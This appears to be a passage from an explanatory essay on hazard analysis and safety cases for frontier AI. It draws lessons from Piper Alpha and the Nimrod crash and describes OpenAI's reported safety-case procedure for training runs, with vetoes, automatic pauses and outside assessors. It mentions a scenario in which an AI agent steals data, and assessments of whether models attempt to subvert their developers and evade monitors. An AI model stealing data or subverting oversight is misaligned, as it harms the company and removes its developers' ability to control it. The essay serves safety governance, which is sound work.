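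In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) tried the method on a published scenario in which a company uses safeguards to stop an AI agent from stealing data. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and worked out how some of them could occur. The analysis identified causes that a less structured approach might miss. Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of the work, and human experts less, because the steps are systematic.

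This evidence is encouraging but early. The scenario was hypothetical, and finding more possible causes doesn't show that a company would have fewer incidents. A stronger trial would have two groups of analysts examine the same system, one using STPA and one not, and later compare their lists with the failures that occurred. Misconfigured test environments would be a good subject, since developers now have several documented cases.

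### Safety cases and their upkeep

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence from all these methods is enough. In Britain, safety cases spread to the offshore oil industry after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended requiring operators to argue that their own installations were safe, instead of only following detailed regulations.

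Lee and colleagues explain that a typical safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the agent cannot spend more than $40,000 in a week". Evidence includes test results and proofs. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims are divided into smaller ones until each has evidence that a reviewer can check.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case should have dealt with the fuel hazard involved, but an official review in 2009 found the document full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work mainly as paperwork.

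*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has published sketches of such cases and notes that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally want a limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the longer experience of safety-critical industries and describes the debate about frontier AI as still at an early stage.

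One difficulty is finding a standard to judge an AI system against. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody ever certified those people or that software. The hospital can't show that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its clerks if it never recorded the clerks' mistakes.

The work of maintaining a safety case depends heavily on how its argument is built. Suppose the hospital's safety case has 60 claims, 45 of which rest on tests of the current model. When the supplier replaces the model, the hospital has to repeat the tests for all 45. If 30 of those claims rested instead on evidence about the gateway and the stock monitor, only 15 would depend on the model, although a new tool could still affect any of the 60. A small protection system therefore reduces the work of maintaining the argument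 as well as the risk of an accident.

OpenAI proposed on September 28, 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

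*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure for approving a training run. The documentation covers training methods, containment and live monitoring. A person from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

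The proposal also requires the company to begin a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. These rules are stronger than an annual review because they connect a broken assumption directly to a decision to stop.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but exclude internal and external deployment. They therefore don't apply when a customer gives the model 40 tools. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases.

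The people with a veto all work for the company whose run they are judging. An aircraft maker must also convince an outside regulator. OpenAI took a step in that direction on November 16, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors whose work would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

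Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.
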